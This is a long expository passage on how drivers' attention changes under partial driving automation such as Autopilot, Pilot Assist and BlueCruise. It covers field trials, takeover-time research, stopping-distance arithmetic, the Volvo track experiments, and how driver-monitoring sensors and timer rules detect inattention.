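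*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compared drivers' glances just before and just after they switched Autopilot off, in 290 cases where nothing urgent had happened. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time and glanced less often at things that matter for driving. Their most common off-road glances were unrelated to driving and went to the area below the windshield and around the center screen. Of these, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 205 feet. Drivers did not make up for this with longer looks ahead.

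Drivers often switch a system off because they are about to do something, such as leave the highway, so the moments around a switch-off may not represent a whole trip. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* therefore also examined the moment of switching on and the steady driving in between, following 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after engaging Autopilot, the drivers looked down and at the center screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent.

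That change came too quickly to be explained by fatigue from monitoring. The drivers seem to have treated the start of automation as a chance to do something else, although as owners they may have learned on earlier trips that they could. Drivers can also reason their way to a mistaken view of the risk. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which drivers said that doing other things was safer with partial automation than without it.

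None of the explanations neatly fits the driver who died in Mountain View, because he already had a reason not to trust Autopilot near that barrier.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

The most detailed evidence on how drivers' behavior changes comes from trials by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or let go of the wheel. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to Reagan in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS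 Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020).

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, extended the trial to 29 people. Volvo updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A was the original ten, group B drove after the first update, and group C drove after both. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, has the detailed figures. The table gives the share of highway driving time drivers spent eating, grooming, holding or using a phone, operating the car's controls, or doing something similar with their hands.

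| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist analyzed (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

In groups A and B, the share of Pilot Assist time spent on other tasks more than tripled between the first and second halves of the month. Group C spent about a third of the time on other tasks from the beginning.

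Some of these results need caution because they are based on little driving time, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7 percent comes from about 36 minutes of driving, or some nine minutes of other activity among ten people. In group A, the odds of having both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 88, and the estimate is based on less than four minutes of hands-off time. Hardly anyone in group B took both hands off the wheel.

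The measure also combines activities of different risk. Over the whole trial, group C held a phone 9 percent of the time but manipulated one only 0.5 percent of the time, and a driver can hold a phone without looking at it.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but the detailed figures do not support that for the month as a whole. Weighted by hours, groups A and B both spent about 11 percent of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks, compared with about 14 and 12 percent of their manual driving time, respectively. Their increases came in the second half of the month, and only group B's was statistically clear for all the tasks combined. Group C's excess over manual driving was clear in the first two weeks but not in the last two. The trial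 is good evidence that drivers' behavior changes as they get used to the system, but weak evidence of how large the change is.

### Weeks, months and hours of use

Group C may have learned faster because its drivers used Pilot Assist more. They averaged two hours each of analyzed driving with the system in the first two weeks, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. Reagan and colleagues suggest that long exposure to roads where the system performs well may explain the early distraction. If so, hours of smooth driving would matter more than weeks since delivery.

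Group C differed in other ways, though. The researchers had recruited it from people who drove more on highways. Its training emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. After the first update, the steering also seemed to stay on through curves and past exits where it used to drop out, so drivers had fewer interruptions. The trial cannot separate the effects of these differences.

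Attention tiring during a trip is unlikely to explain much of what these drivers did. The average trip included only 13 minutes of highway driving, well short of Bainbridge's half hour. Attention can start to slip sooner than that, but a decline within each trip would not explain why groups A and B behaved differently in the third week than in the first.

Mueller and colleagues saw a similar drift in 14 people new to partial automation who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel around Autopilot's basic hands-on-wheel reminders was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. They also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving, partly because they had learned how the warnings worked. The researchers coded video only during the reminders and for ten seconds on either side, so the increase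 over all driving could be smaller.

None of these trials followed drivers for more than a month. The Tesla owners had owned their cars for longer, but their first days of driving weren't recorded, so nobody can say how much their behavior had changed. It is unclear whether inattention levels off, keeps growing, or drops back after a scare.

### Whether automation frees attention for the road

Partial automation could in principle make drivers more attentive, because steering and holding a speed take effort that could instead go to watching nearby traffic, signs and the road further ahead.

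Some laboratory evidence supports this. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman's team let software take over one of the three simulator tasks for ten minutes at a time. When the software did the target tracking, which resembles steering, people monitored the gauges better. The gain shrank with practice.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's on-road study *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* measured workload with a detection response task, in which drivers react to a small signal while driving. Slower reactions indicate that driving is taking up more of their attention. Workload was higher under Level 2 automation than in manual driving, which the researchers took as a sign that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. It could equally mean that drivers were busy working out what an unfamiliar system would do next.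 The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures drivers' spare capacity but not what occupies the rest of their attention.

The participants then drove the cars for six to eight weeks and repeated the test. According to a summary of *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, their attention under automation had by then fallen significantly on the simpler highway. As they gained experience in daily use, they received more warnings from the system and did more secondary tasks. But recordings of brain activity gave no evidence that drivers were less engaged under automation, and automation had no effect on fatigue or fidgeting. Drivers also used it less when driving became more demanding, so they used some judgment about when to rely on it.

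Adaptive cruise control alone seems to do less harm than cruise control combined with lane centering. In the 2021 Volvo trial, drivers using only cruise control were about as disengaged as in manual driving, or less so. The same project gave ten other volunteers a Range Rover Evoque that had cruise control but no lane centering, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *US study shows drivers let their focus slip*. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers of that car looked at or picked up a phone more often with cruise control on, and increasingly so as they got used to it, but they did not text more and were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel. In the larger Volvo trial, group B did more unrelated things with cruise control than without it in the last two weeks, though that result is based on less than an hour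 of driving.

Steering is the likely reason for the difference. A driver using only cruise control still has to keep the car in its lane, and will drift out of it after looking away for too long. Lane centering prevents that drift, which removes a prompt to look up.

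## How much time a driver has to correct a failure

A driver who notices that the car is not braking for a stopped vehicle may still be too late. The car keeps its speed while the driver reacts, and then it needs more distance to stop. Adding the two gives the stopping distance:

distance = v × t + v² / 2a

In this formula, v is the car's speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the rate at which braking slows the car. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered while the driver reacts and quadruples the distance covered while braking.

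### Stopping from highway speed

At 75 mph, a car covers 33.5 m every second. If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and then slows the car at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car travels 50 m before the brakes engage and another 80 m while braking. The total is about 130 m (430 feet). The reaction time and braking rate are assumptions that suit an alert driver in good conditions. On a wet road where the car slows at 4 m/s², the total is about 190 m.

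A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds at 75 mph travels 168 m, more than the whole stopping distance. The driver can react only after looking up, so the car needs nearly 300 m to stop, measured from the start of the glance. The table shows the stopping distance for other speeds and reaction times, with the same hard braking, rounded to the nearest 5 m.

| Speed | 1-second reaction | 1.5-second reaction | 2.5-second reaction | Five-second glance, then 1.5-second reaction |
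|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 50 m | 60 m | 80 m | 160 m |
| 60 mph | 80 m | 90 m | 120 m | 225 m |
| 75 mph | 115 m | 130 m | 165 m | 300 m |

The same formula gives the time the driver can wait before braking, which is the time to impact minus v / 2a. At 75 mph, v / 2a is 2.4 seconds, so if a stopped car is four seconds ahead, the driver has 1.6 seconds to get a foot on the brake.

A driver who brakes slightly late can still hit an obstacle at high speed, because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of the braking distance. If the obstacle is 130 m away and the driver reacts in 2.5 seconds instead of 1.5, the car hits it at nearly 50 mph.

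At high speed, steering around an obstacle takes less distance than braking to a stop. Moving 2 m sideways at a firm lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about one second, during which a car at 75 mph travels 34 m. Braking to a stop from that speed takes 80 m. The 34 m estimate leaves out the time the car needs to start turning and to straighten out. The next lane must also be empty, and a driver who has been looking at a phone may not know whether it is.

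### From looking up to acting

To take over, the driver has to look up, understand the scene, decide what to do and act, which may include putting down a phone and moving a foot to the brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence and measures takeover time from a request or a critical event to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The steps can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is ahead.

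Looking back at the road seems to take a driver less time than the rest of correcting a failure. Louw (2016) studied 75 drivers using simulated Level 2 automation. Some had a clear view, some had fog on the screen, and some also had a visual task or a memory task. When the researchers asked them to attend to a developing event, the groups first looked at different places, but those differences disappeared within a second. The groups did not differ in how many drivers crashed. Drivers who crashed in the first critical event moved their eyes erratically, which suggests they were looking without yet knowing what mattered.

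Understanding the scene takes longer, partly because a distant stopped car looks much like a distant moving one. The main visual cue is looming, the growth of the car's image as the driver approaches. An alert driver at 75 mph must start reacting by 130 m, where the image grows only about a seventh as fast as it does at 50 m for the same closing speed.

Partial automation also complicates the driver's decision. Besides braking or steering, as in manual driving, a driver supervising the system can wait to see whether the car will respond.

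### Measured takeover times

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation does not include the differences among drivers within each experiment. At 75 mph, a reaction time of 2.72 seconds increases the stopping distance from 130 m to about 171 m.

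Much of the range came from differences in urgency between experiments. In one, drivers had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown and they took 19.8 seconds. In direct comparisons, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with a long time budget than with a short one. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their position before they take over, so the overall mean probably overstates how long a typical driver needs in an emergency.

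Comparisons within experiments are more useful because only one condition changes at a time. The table gives the average change in takeover time that Zhang and colleagues calculated.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having closed eyes beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer (few experiments) |
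| Having other traffic around | 0.49 seconds longer (few experiments) |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Getting a takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |

At 75 mph, a car travels about 45 m in the extra 1.33 seconds that drivers holding a device take to resume control. A statistical model that allowed for other differences between the experiments gave a delay of about 0.56 seconds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. All three of the team's methods indicated that holding a device slows the takeover. The delay is probably physical, since drivers may need more time to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

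Average takeover times were 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at higher levels. This does not show that Level 2 drivers are readier to respond, because experiments at Level 3 and above tended to give people the longer takeover periods those levels require and the non-driving tasks they permit.

### The slow drivers behind the average

A crash happens when a driver takes longer to respond than the situation allows, so the number of crashes depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average response time. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 drivers have three seconds to respond. Everyone in the first group responds in 2.5 seconds. In the second group, 90 drivers respond in 1.5 seconds and 10 respond in eight. The second group is faster on average, at 2.15 seconds, but has 10 crashes while the first has none.

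The second group's average looks even better, at 1.5 seconds, if its 10 slow drivers never respond, because they have no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues note that the experiments they combined left such drivers out of the reported means, which therefore underestimate the true delay.

Conditions that slow drivers on average also tend to make their takeover times vary more. In the experiments that reported both, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A phone may therefore lengthen the slowest responses by much more than 1.33 seconds. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget, partly because crashes may involve extreme cases such as a sleeping driver.

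Response time also doesn't show whether a driver responded safely. In some experiments, drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where drivers may feel less pressure to act because nobody can be hurt.

### Silent failures

Most takeover experiments include a request, an alert for the driver to take control. Of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from experiments with one. A driver who gets a request knows that something is wrong and that the car will not deal with it. In a silent failure, the driver has to work out both without an alert.

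The 0.58-second advantage of a takeover request probably understates the difference on the road. Experimenters time the response to a silent failure from an event they chose, and drivers in an experiment have some reason to expect a failure. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis also tested the same people in more than one condition, and people take over about a second faster the second time. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated trial contained a silent failure that put the car on course for a side collision with a motorcycle. The researchers told participants beforehand that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. That design suits a study of how people intervene, but drivers on the road get no warning before their first silent failure, which may come after months of trouble-free trips.

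Drivers respond sooner if they can predict a failure. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognize situations that the automation could not handle, and compared their responses in those situations with their responses to failures nobody could foresee, such as an algorithmic error. When a failure was predictable, drivers changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. The sample is small, but the result bears on Ford's decision to have its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. Drivers can predict that the system will ignore a stopped car only if they know about that rule, which the owner's manual left out.

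Drivers supervising automation act later than manual drivers even when the automation has not failed. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using hands-off Level 2 made their first relevant maneuver later than manual drivers and were closer in time to a collision. Most manual drivers responded to hazards proactively. For example, a driver who eases off the accelerator when a pedestrian approaches the curb has more time to react than one who waits for the car to slow.

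### Attentive drivers who still crashed

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Volvo researchers Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road was enough to prevent a crash. They ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. All the drivers were Volvo employees, but none worked on developing automation. Each spent 30 minutes supervising a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably while following another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The car ahead then swerved to reveal a stationary object in the lane, either a balloon made to look like a car or a filled garbage bag.

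In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise the automation and no reminders. During the half hour, 11 of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle, a balloon car. The automation braked for it. Only six people steered, and only one of them began before the automatic braking did.

The second experiment removed the automatic braking and added safeguards. Sixteen people read a short manual on the system's limits and their duty to intervene, and the car displayed reminders when they looked away too much. Nobody looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, but five of the 16 still hit the garbage bag.

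In the third experiment, 60 people received about half an hour of training, including videos of situations where they would have to brake or steer. They were told that the car did not detect objects in the road. Half the group also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 crashed.

Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object even though they were looking toward it. The rule about holding the wheel showed no benefit. Nine of the 30 drivers under the rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it in the same experiment. The groups were so small that the rule's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a cut of about 15 percentage points in the crash rate to an increase of nearly 30.

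Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analyzed video of the same 76 drivers to time their responses. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the car passed over a crest. The lead car then blocked the view until it began to swerve, 3.5 seconds before the test car reached the object, and the object was fully visible at 2.5 seconds. In the third experiment, the typical driver showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object but began to steer only 1.3 to 1.6 seconds before.

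The drivers who crashed generally reacted late or not at all. About a third never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. All 55 drivers who avoided the object had their hands on the wheel and had started steering at least a second before reaching it. Six of them also braked.

At 70 km/h, hard braking takes about 27 m, so a driver who first realized the danger 60 m away, as the lead car moved aside, had about 1.7 seconds to get on the brake. Covering those 60 m would take about three seconds at that speed. At 75 mph, a three-second warning would leave only 0.6 seconds to get on the brake.

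### Waiting for the car to act

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, and by the time they realized it would not, they had too little time left. Several of these drivers told the researchers that they had trusted the car. In a related analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

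Drivers who reported low trust in the car's ability to handle the situation typically started steering 1.9 seconds before the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for drivers who reported high trust. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, while 21 of the 46 high-trust drivers did. Trust does not fully explain the crashes, because the other 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. They tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference was not statistically clear.

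Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts what it is about to see and prompts action when the prediction fails. A driver in manual control expects to brake for an obstacle, so seeing it grow larger is an immediate signal to act. A driver who expects the car to brake lets the obstacle grow larger before concluding that something is wrong. This would explain why drivers who had noticed the object long before still waited, although the experiments did not test the theory directly.

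In the flight simulations, by contrast, complacency appeared only when other tasks competed for attention. Volvo's drivers had no such tasks, and nearly all had their eyes on the road in the last two seconds.

### Objections to the Volvo result

The drivers who crashed were looking ahead at the end, but they may have been less attentive than that suggests. A related analysis found that about 70 percent of them had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Some also said they had not noticed the object before the lead car moved, even though their eyes were on the road when it was visible. They may have looked toward it without taking it in, an effect called inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues consider the drivers' expectations a more likely explanation, but their data cannot rule out inattentional blindness for every driver.

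The setting may also have made the drivers less careful. They knew they were in a study, two test leaders sat in the car, and there was no other traffic on the track. Some who hit the garbage bag said the test was controlled and a collision probably would not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The choice of object is unlikely to account for most of the crashes. Although a driver might reasonably run over a bag, drivers hit the balloon car about as often, in eight of 30 cases compared with 13 of 46 for the bag.

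The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit an obstacle may explain why they did nothing by saying they trusted the car. A carmaker's employees may also trust its cars more than other drivers do.

The experiments had no comparison group driving the same route by hand, so they cannot show how many of the crashes automation caused. A few manual drivers might also have hit an object that another car suddenly revealed. With 76 drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 28 percent figure runs from about 19 to 39 percent.

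These objections don't overturn the basic result that reminders and training can keep people looking ahead without getting all of them to act in time. Recordings of where drivers were looking before real crashes, such as those involving BlueCruise, offer a separate way to check it. The later video analysis is not an independent replication, because it covers the same people and two of its four authors also worked on the original study. More recent experiments mostly test other kinds of failure.

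### Silent steering failures

When lane centering fails without warning, the driver has until the car leaves its lane to correct the steering. At 75 mph, a car pointed one degree away from the lane's direction moves sideways at about 0.6 m/s. If its tires start 0.9 m from the line, it crosses in about 1.5 seconds. A smaller angle gives the driver more time but is harder to notice.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* used a similar measure, grading failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did not intervene. The researchers varied this time widely so that drivers would not get used to a few failures, and they also tested drivers under extra mental load. In the laboratory, drivers can respond to an urgent and obvious steering failure in about one to two seconds, but their steering may take much longer to settle. In an experiment cited in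 *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), drivers busy with other tasks responded more slowly and strayed from their lane more often.

Keeping hands on the wheel seems to help more with steering failures than with missed obstacles. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) tested drivers with a silent Level 2 failure that let the car drift across the lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel took 3.7 seconds on average to start steering, and those with their hands off took 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. At 75 mph, a car would travel about 160 m in the extra 4.8 seconds.

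This is consistent with the Volvo result. A driver holding the wheel can feel the car turn and may resist the movement by reflex, but gets no such cue when the car fails to brake. Pipkorn and colleagues had suggested that holding the wheel might help with steering errors, even though it did not help their drivers avoid a stationary object. A driver holding the wheel loosely could still let it turn, and 3.7 seconds is too long for a sharp drift that crosses the line in 1.5 seconds.

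Drivers can also watch a steering failure without correcting it. Halfway through Volvo's second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of 16 drivers did not intervene. For those six, the drift lasted eight to 18 seconds, far longer than a driver needs to turn the wheel. Experiencing the drift 15 minutes before the garbage bag also did not reliably prepare the group for it.

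### When watching the road is enough

A driver almost always needs to be looking at the road to correct a failure. A driver at 75 mph who could recognize a stopped car 200 m ahead would have about 3.6 seconds to react. A two-second glance away at the wrong moment would use more than half of that time, and a five-second glance would use all of it.

Watching the road is enough if the failure develops slowly, the hazard is visible early and the driver expects to deal with it. The driver can then start braking before the car should have. Watching is often not enough if a car ahead hides the obstacle until the last few seconds, or if the driver sees the hazard but waits for the system to brake. At 75 mph, even an attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds cannot stop in time for an obstacle revealed three seconds ahead, though steering may still avoid it.

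In the earlier comparison of braking thresholds, the design that brakes less readily stopped being safer once drivers failed to catch about 5 percent of the cars it missed. In the Volvo track test, 28 percent of drivers failed to avoid the object despite reminders and instructions. The rate on real roads may be much lower, but a carmaker that relies on drivers to catch obstacles the system misses needs evidence that they catch them far more reliably than the drivers in the Volvo test did.

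## How cars measure whether the driver is watching

A car's driver monitoring system uses sensors to measure what the driver's hands, head and eyes are doing, and software to estimate attention from those measurements. It cannot directly measure whether the driver is ready to take over. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2023) distinguishes direct monitoring, in which a sensor observes the driver, from indirect monitoring, which relies on something else, such as steering input.

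A torque sensor in the steering and a touch-sensitive wheel detect the driver's hands, while a camera tracks the face and eyes. Having hands on the wheel seems to help drivers more when the system steers wrongly than when it misses an obstacle.

### Force on the steering wheel

A steering-torque sensor measures how hard the driver is twisting the wheel. Electric power steering already needs that measurement, so a carmaker can use it to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel without adding much hardware. If the sensor registers no twist for a set time, which was 15 seconds in the Mach-E's hands-on mode, the software classifies the driver as having let go and starts issuing warnings.

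The sensor measures the torque on the steering wheel, so it can miss hands that are resting there. If a driver rests one hand on the right side of a wheel with a radius of 18 cm, pulling down with a force of 5 newtons (about the weight of half a kilogram), the torque is 0.9 newton-meters. If the other hand pulls down equally on the left side, the two torques cancel and the sensor detects nothing. A driver holding the wheel properly with both hands on a straight road can therefore get a false alarm and have to nudge the wheel to stop it.

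Failing to detect an inattentive driver is the more dangerous error. One hand hanging from the wheel can produce enough torque to register as engagement while the driver reads a phone held in the other. In 2020 the NTSB again recommended a better method to six carmakers whose Level 2 systems judged engagement by torque alone. It rates five of their responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable.

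### Touch-sensitive wheels

Some cars have a conductive layer in the rim of the steering wheel. A hand near the layer changes its capacitance, or ability to store electric charge, as a finger does on a phone screen. The sensor can detect a grip too light to twist the wheel, so it avoids the false alarms that a torque sensor gives in that case.

A touch-sensing steering wheel gives false alarms when electrical contact is weak, for example through thick gloves. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) addresses this problem in the car's other controls by accepting a touch-sensitive substitute for a physical button only if it responds to cold, dry, wet or gloved fingers.

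Touch-sensitive wheels have the same main weakness as torque sensors, because neither detects where the driver is looking. Some drivers also use devices that imitate hands on the wheel, and IIHS rates cars partly on how well they resist these devices.

### From a camera image to a gaze zone

A driver-facing camera usually works with infrared light, which the driver cannot see. It may sit on the steering column, as in the Mach-E, or near the mirror or the windshield pillar. The software typically goes through these steps many times a second:

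1. Find the face in the image and locate features such as the corners of the eyes, the nose and the mouth.
2. Estimate the head pose, meaning how far the head has turned or tilted, from the positions of those features.
3. Locate the pupils and estimate which way the eyes point relative to the head.
4. Combine head pose and eye direction into a line of sight.
5. Compare the line of sight with a stored map of the cabin and pick the zone it meets.

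The Mach-E's map had zones including the windshield, the instrument panel, the upper and lower parts of the center screen, the side windows and the footwells. Only looking through the windshield counted as attentive. Looking out of a side window before changing lanes ran down the same timer as reading a phone.

The software needs both head pose and eye direction because drivers can look away by turning their heads or by moving mostly their eyes. Euro NCAP calls the first an "owl" movement and the second a "lizard" movement. A system that tracks only the head detects a driver who turns to a passenger but can miss one who faces forward and reads a phone held low. If eye tracking fails completely but head tracking continues, Euro NCAP classes the system as degraded.

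Even when the camera has a clear view of both eyes, the system can only estimate where the driver is looking. Ford's system had a maximum error of 4.1 degrees, which the NTSB calculated as 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windshield for a driver sitting 36 inches from it. Near that edge, the software could mistake a look at the top of the dashboard for a look at the road, or a look at the road for a look at the instruments. A carmaker can avoid false alarms by enlarging the area that the system treats as the windshield, but the system will then miss more glances at the dashboard.

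Small tracking errors matter more where the zones are close together. Carmakers may want to let drivers look at the speedometer for longer than at a message, but the two displays can be a few inches apart. According to Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), a system that cannot reliably tell such zones apart has to apply the same three-second limit to both, so it warns drivers more often while they are doing something useful. Seeing Machines sells driver-monitoring technology and benefits if carmakers want more accurate tracking, but the short distance between the displays supports its point.

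More accurate gaze tracking would not solve every problem, because the direction of a driver's gaze does not show how far away the driver is looking. The Mach-E's system counted looking at a phone held at the top of the wheel as looking at the road because the phone was in the same direction as the road behind it.

### Two timer rules

Once the software has assigned each glance to a zone, a timer rule turns the sequence of zones into a verdict. Ford's 2022 rule was simple:

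1. Start a timer when the driver's gaze leaves the windshield zone.
2. If the system detects a forward gaze of at least 0.2 seconds, set the timer to zero.
3. If the timer reaches 5 seconds, warn the driver.

Ford told the NTSB of one exception. If the driver was looking at a distant spot such as the floor when the combined sound and visual warning came, the driver had to look at the road for longer to reset the timer.

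Euro NCAP tests for a single long glance and also for repeated short ones. With the reset time that the NTSB gives for the protocol, the rule is:

1. If the driver looks away continuously for 3 seconds, warn.
2. Add up all the time the driver has looked away in the past 30 seconds. If the total reaches 10 seconds, warn.
3. If the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds without a break, set the total to zero.

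Under this rule, manufacturers can set the limit for a long glance anywhere from 3 to 4 seconds. For a reset, the current protocol requires the driver's attention to return to the road long enough to "fully interpret the road situation", rather than for a fixed 2 seconds. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), laboratories use the reset time that each manufacturer declares. Euro NCAP also accepts other ways of detecting repeated short glances, so two cars with the same score may warn at different times.

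### The same glances under both rules

Suppose a driver at 75 mph is typing an address into a phone on her lap and looks up briefly between words. The table shows each timer's value at the end of each glance.

| Time (seconds) | Where she looks | Ford's timer | Euro NCAP's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | Phone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 to 2.9 | Road | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2.9 to 4.9 | Phone | 2.0 | 4.5 |
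| 4.9 to 5.5 | Road | 0 | 4.5 |
| 5.5 to 8.3 | Phone | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 8.3 to 8.6 | Road | 0 | 7.3 |
| 8.6 to 11.5 | Phone | 2.9 | 10.2 |

Under Euro NCAP's rule, the car warns her at 11.3 seconds, when she has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds. By then the car has traveled about 380 m, and she has looked at the road for 1.3 seconds altogether. Under Ford's rule, she would never get a warning if she kept up this pattern, because no single glance at the phone lasts 5 seconds.

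If her second look at the road had lasted 2 seconds instead of 0.6, Euro NCAP's total would have reset to zero. It would have been only 5.7 seconds at the end of the sequence, and neither rule would have triggered a warning.

The reset largely determines how much inattention a rule tolerates. Under Ford's rule, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, with her eyes off the road 96 percent of the time. Under Euro NCAP's rule with a 2-second reset, she could split 9.9 seconds of looking away into four glances, look up for 0.2 seconds between them, and then watch the road for 2 seconds before repeating the pattern. Her eyes would be off the road 79 percent of the time. Without any reset, the limit of 10 seconds in 30 would reduce that to about a third of the time.

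Drivers don't time their glances, but they do learn how the warnings work, as Mueller's Tesla drivers did within a month. A reset makes sense after a driver has watched the road for several seconds, because she has probably caught up with the traffic and a warning about her earlier glances would be annoying and late. A fifth of a second is too short to catch up. In Louw's simulator study, drivers took up to a second just to start looking at the same places as one another.

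Because a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset the timer, a brief measurement error could reset it too. The Mach-E logged the driver's gaze five times a second, so 0.2 seconds was one entry in the log. If the software briefly misread a look at the dashboard as a look at the windshield, the driver could get another five seconds. The NTSB concluded that Ford's system did not effectively reduce visual distraction because brief glances at the road reset it. The agency recommended that Ford make the systems in its new cars warn about short distractions that add up.

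### Sunglasses, darkness and blocked cameras

The camera uses its own infrared light, so it can work at night and through many sunglasses. A lens that looks dark to a person may let most infrared light through. Euro NCAP classifies sunglasses by how much light they pass at the camera's wavelength. To earn points, a system must work through lenses that pass more than 70 percent of that light. With lenses that pass less than 15 percent, the system may stop working but must tell the driver. The protocol does not cover lenses between those two figures.

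Euro NCAP also requires the system to work in light from 1 lux (a dark night) to 100,000 lux (direct sunlight). It must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, of all skin tones, and with beards or face masks. It must also handle eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm, since software could otherwise mistake naturally narrow eyes for closing ones. If a hat, a long fringe, thick eyelash makeup or a hand on top of the wheel stops the system from working, it only has to tell the driver within ten seconds. It has to sound this notice only once per trip, and after that a message on the display is enough. A driver who missed the sound and isn't looking at the display could keep driving without knowing that the system isn't checking her attention.

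Laboratories check some of these claims. In each warning test, the test driver wears one accessory chosen at random from Euro NCAP's list. But Euro NCAP tells laboratories not to test while driving toward or away from direct sun, so evidence on how well the camera works with low sun in the driver's face has to come mainly from the manufacturer.

### Drowsiness and alcohol

Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect only distraction. A separate feature used variability in the driver's steering to detect drowsiness, so it could work only while the driver was steering. When BlueCruise was steering and the driver had the least to do, the car had no feature designed to detect drowsiness.

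A camera can check the driver's eyelids for signs of drowsiness. Euro NCAP defines a microsleep as eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds and sleep as eyes closed for 3 seconds or more. In 3 seconds, a car at 75 mph travels about 100 m. Euro NCAP also awards points for detecting drowsiness earlier, and the system must respond by the time the driver passes level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a self-rating from 1 to 9. The car has no such rating from its driver, so developers have to match signs such as long blinks to the ratings that test subjects give. The system may take up to ten minutes at the start of each trip to learn what is normal for the driver, which is a weakness if the driver sets off tired.

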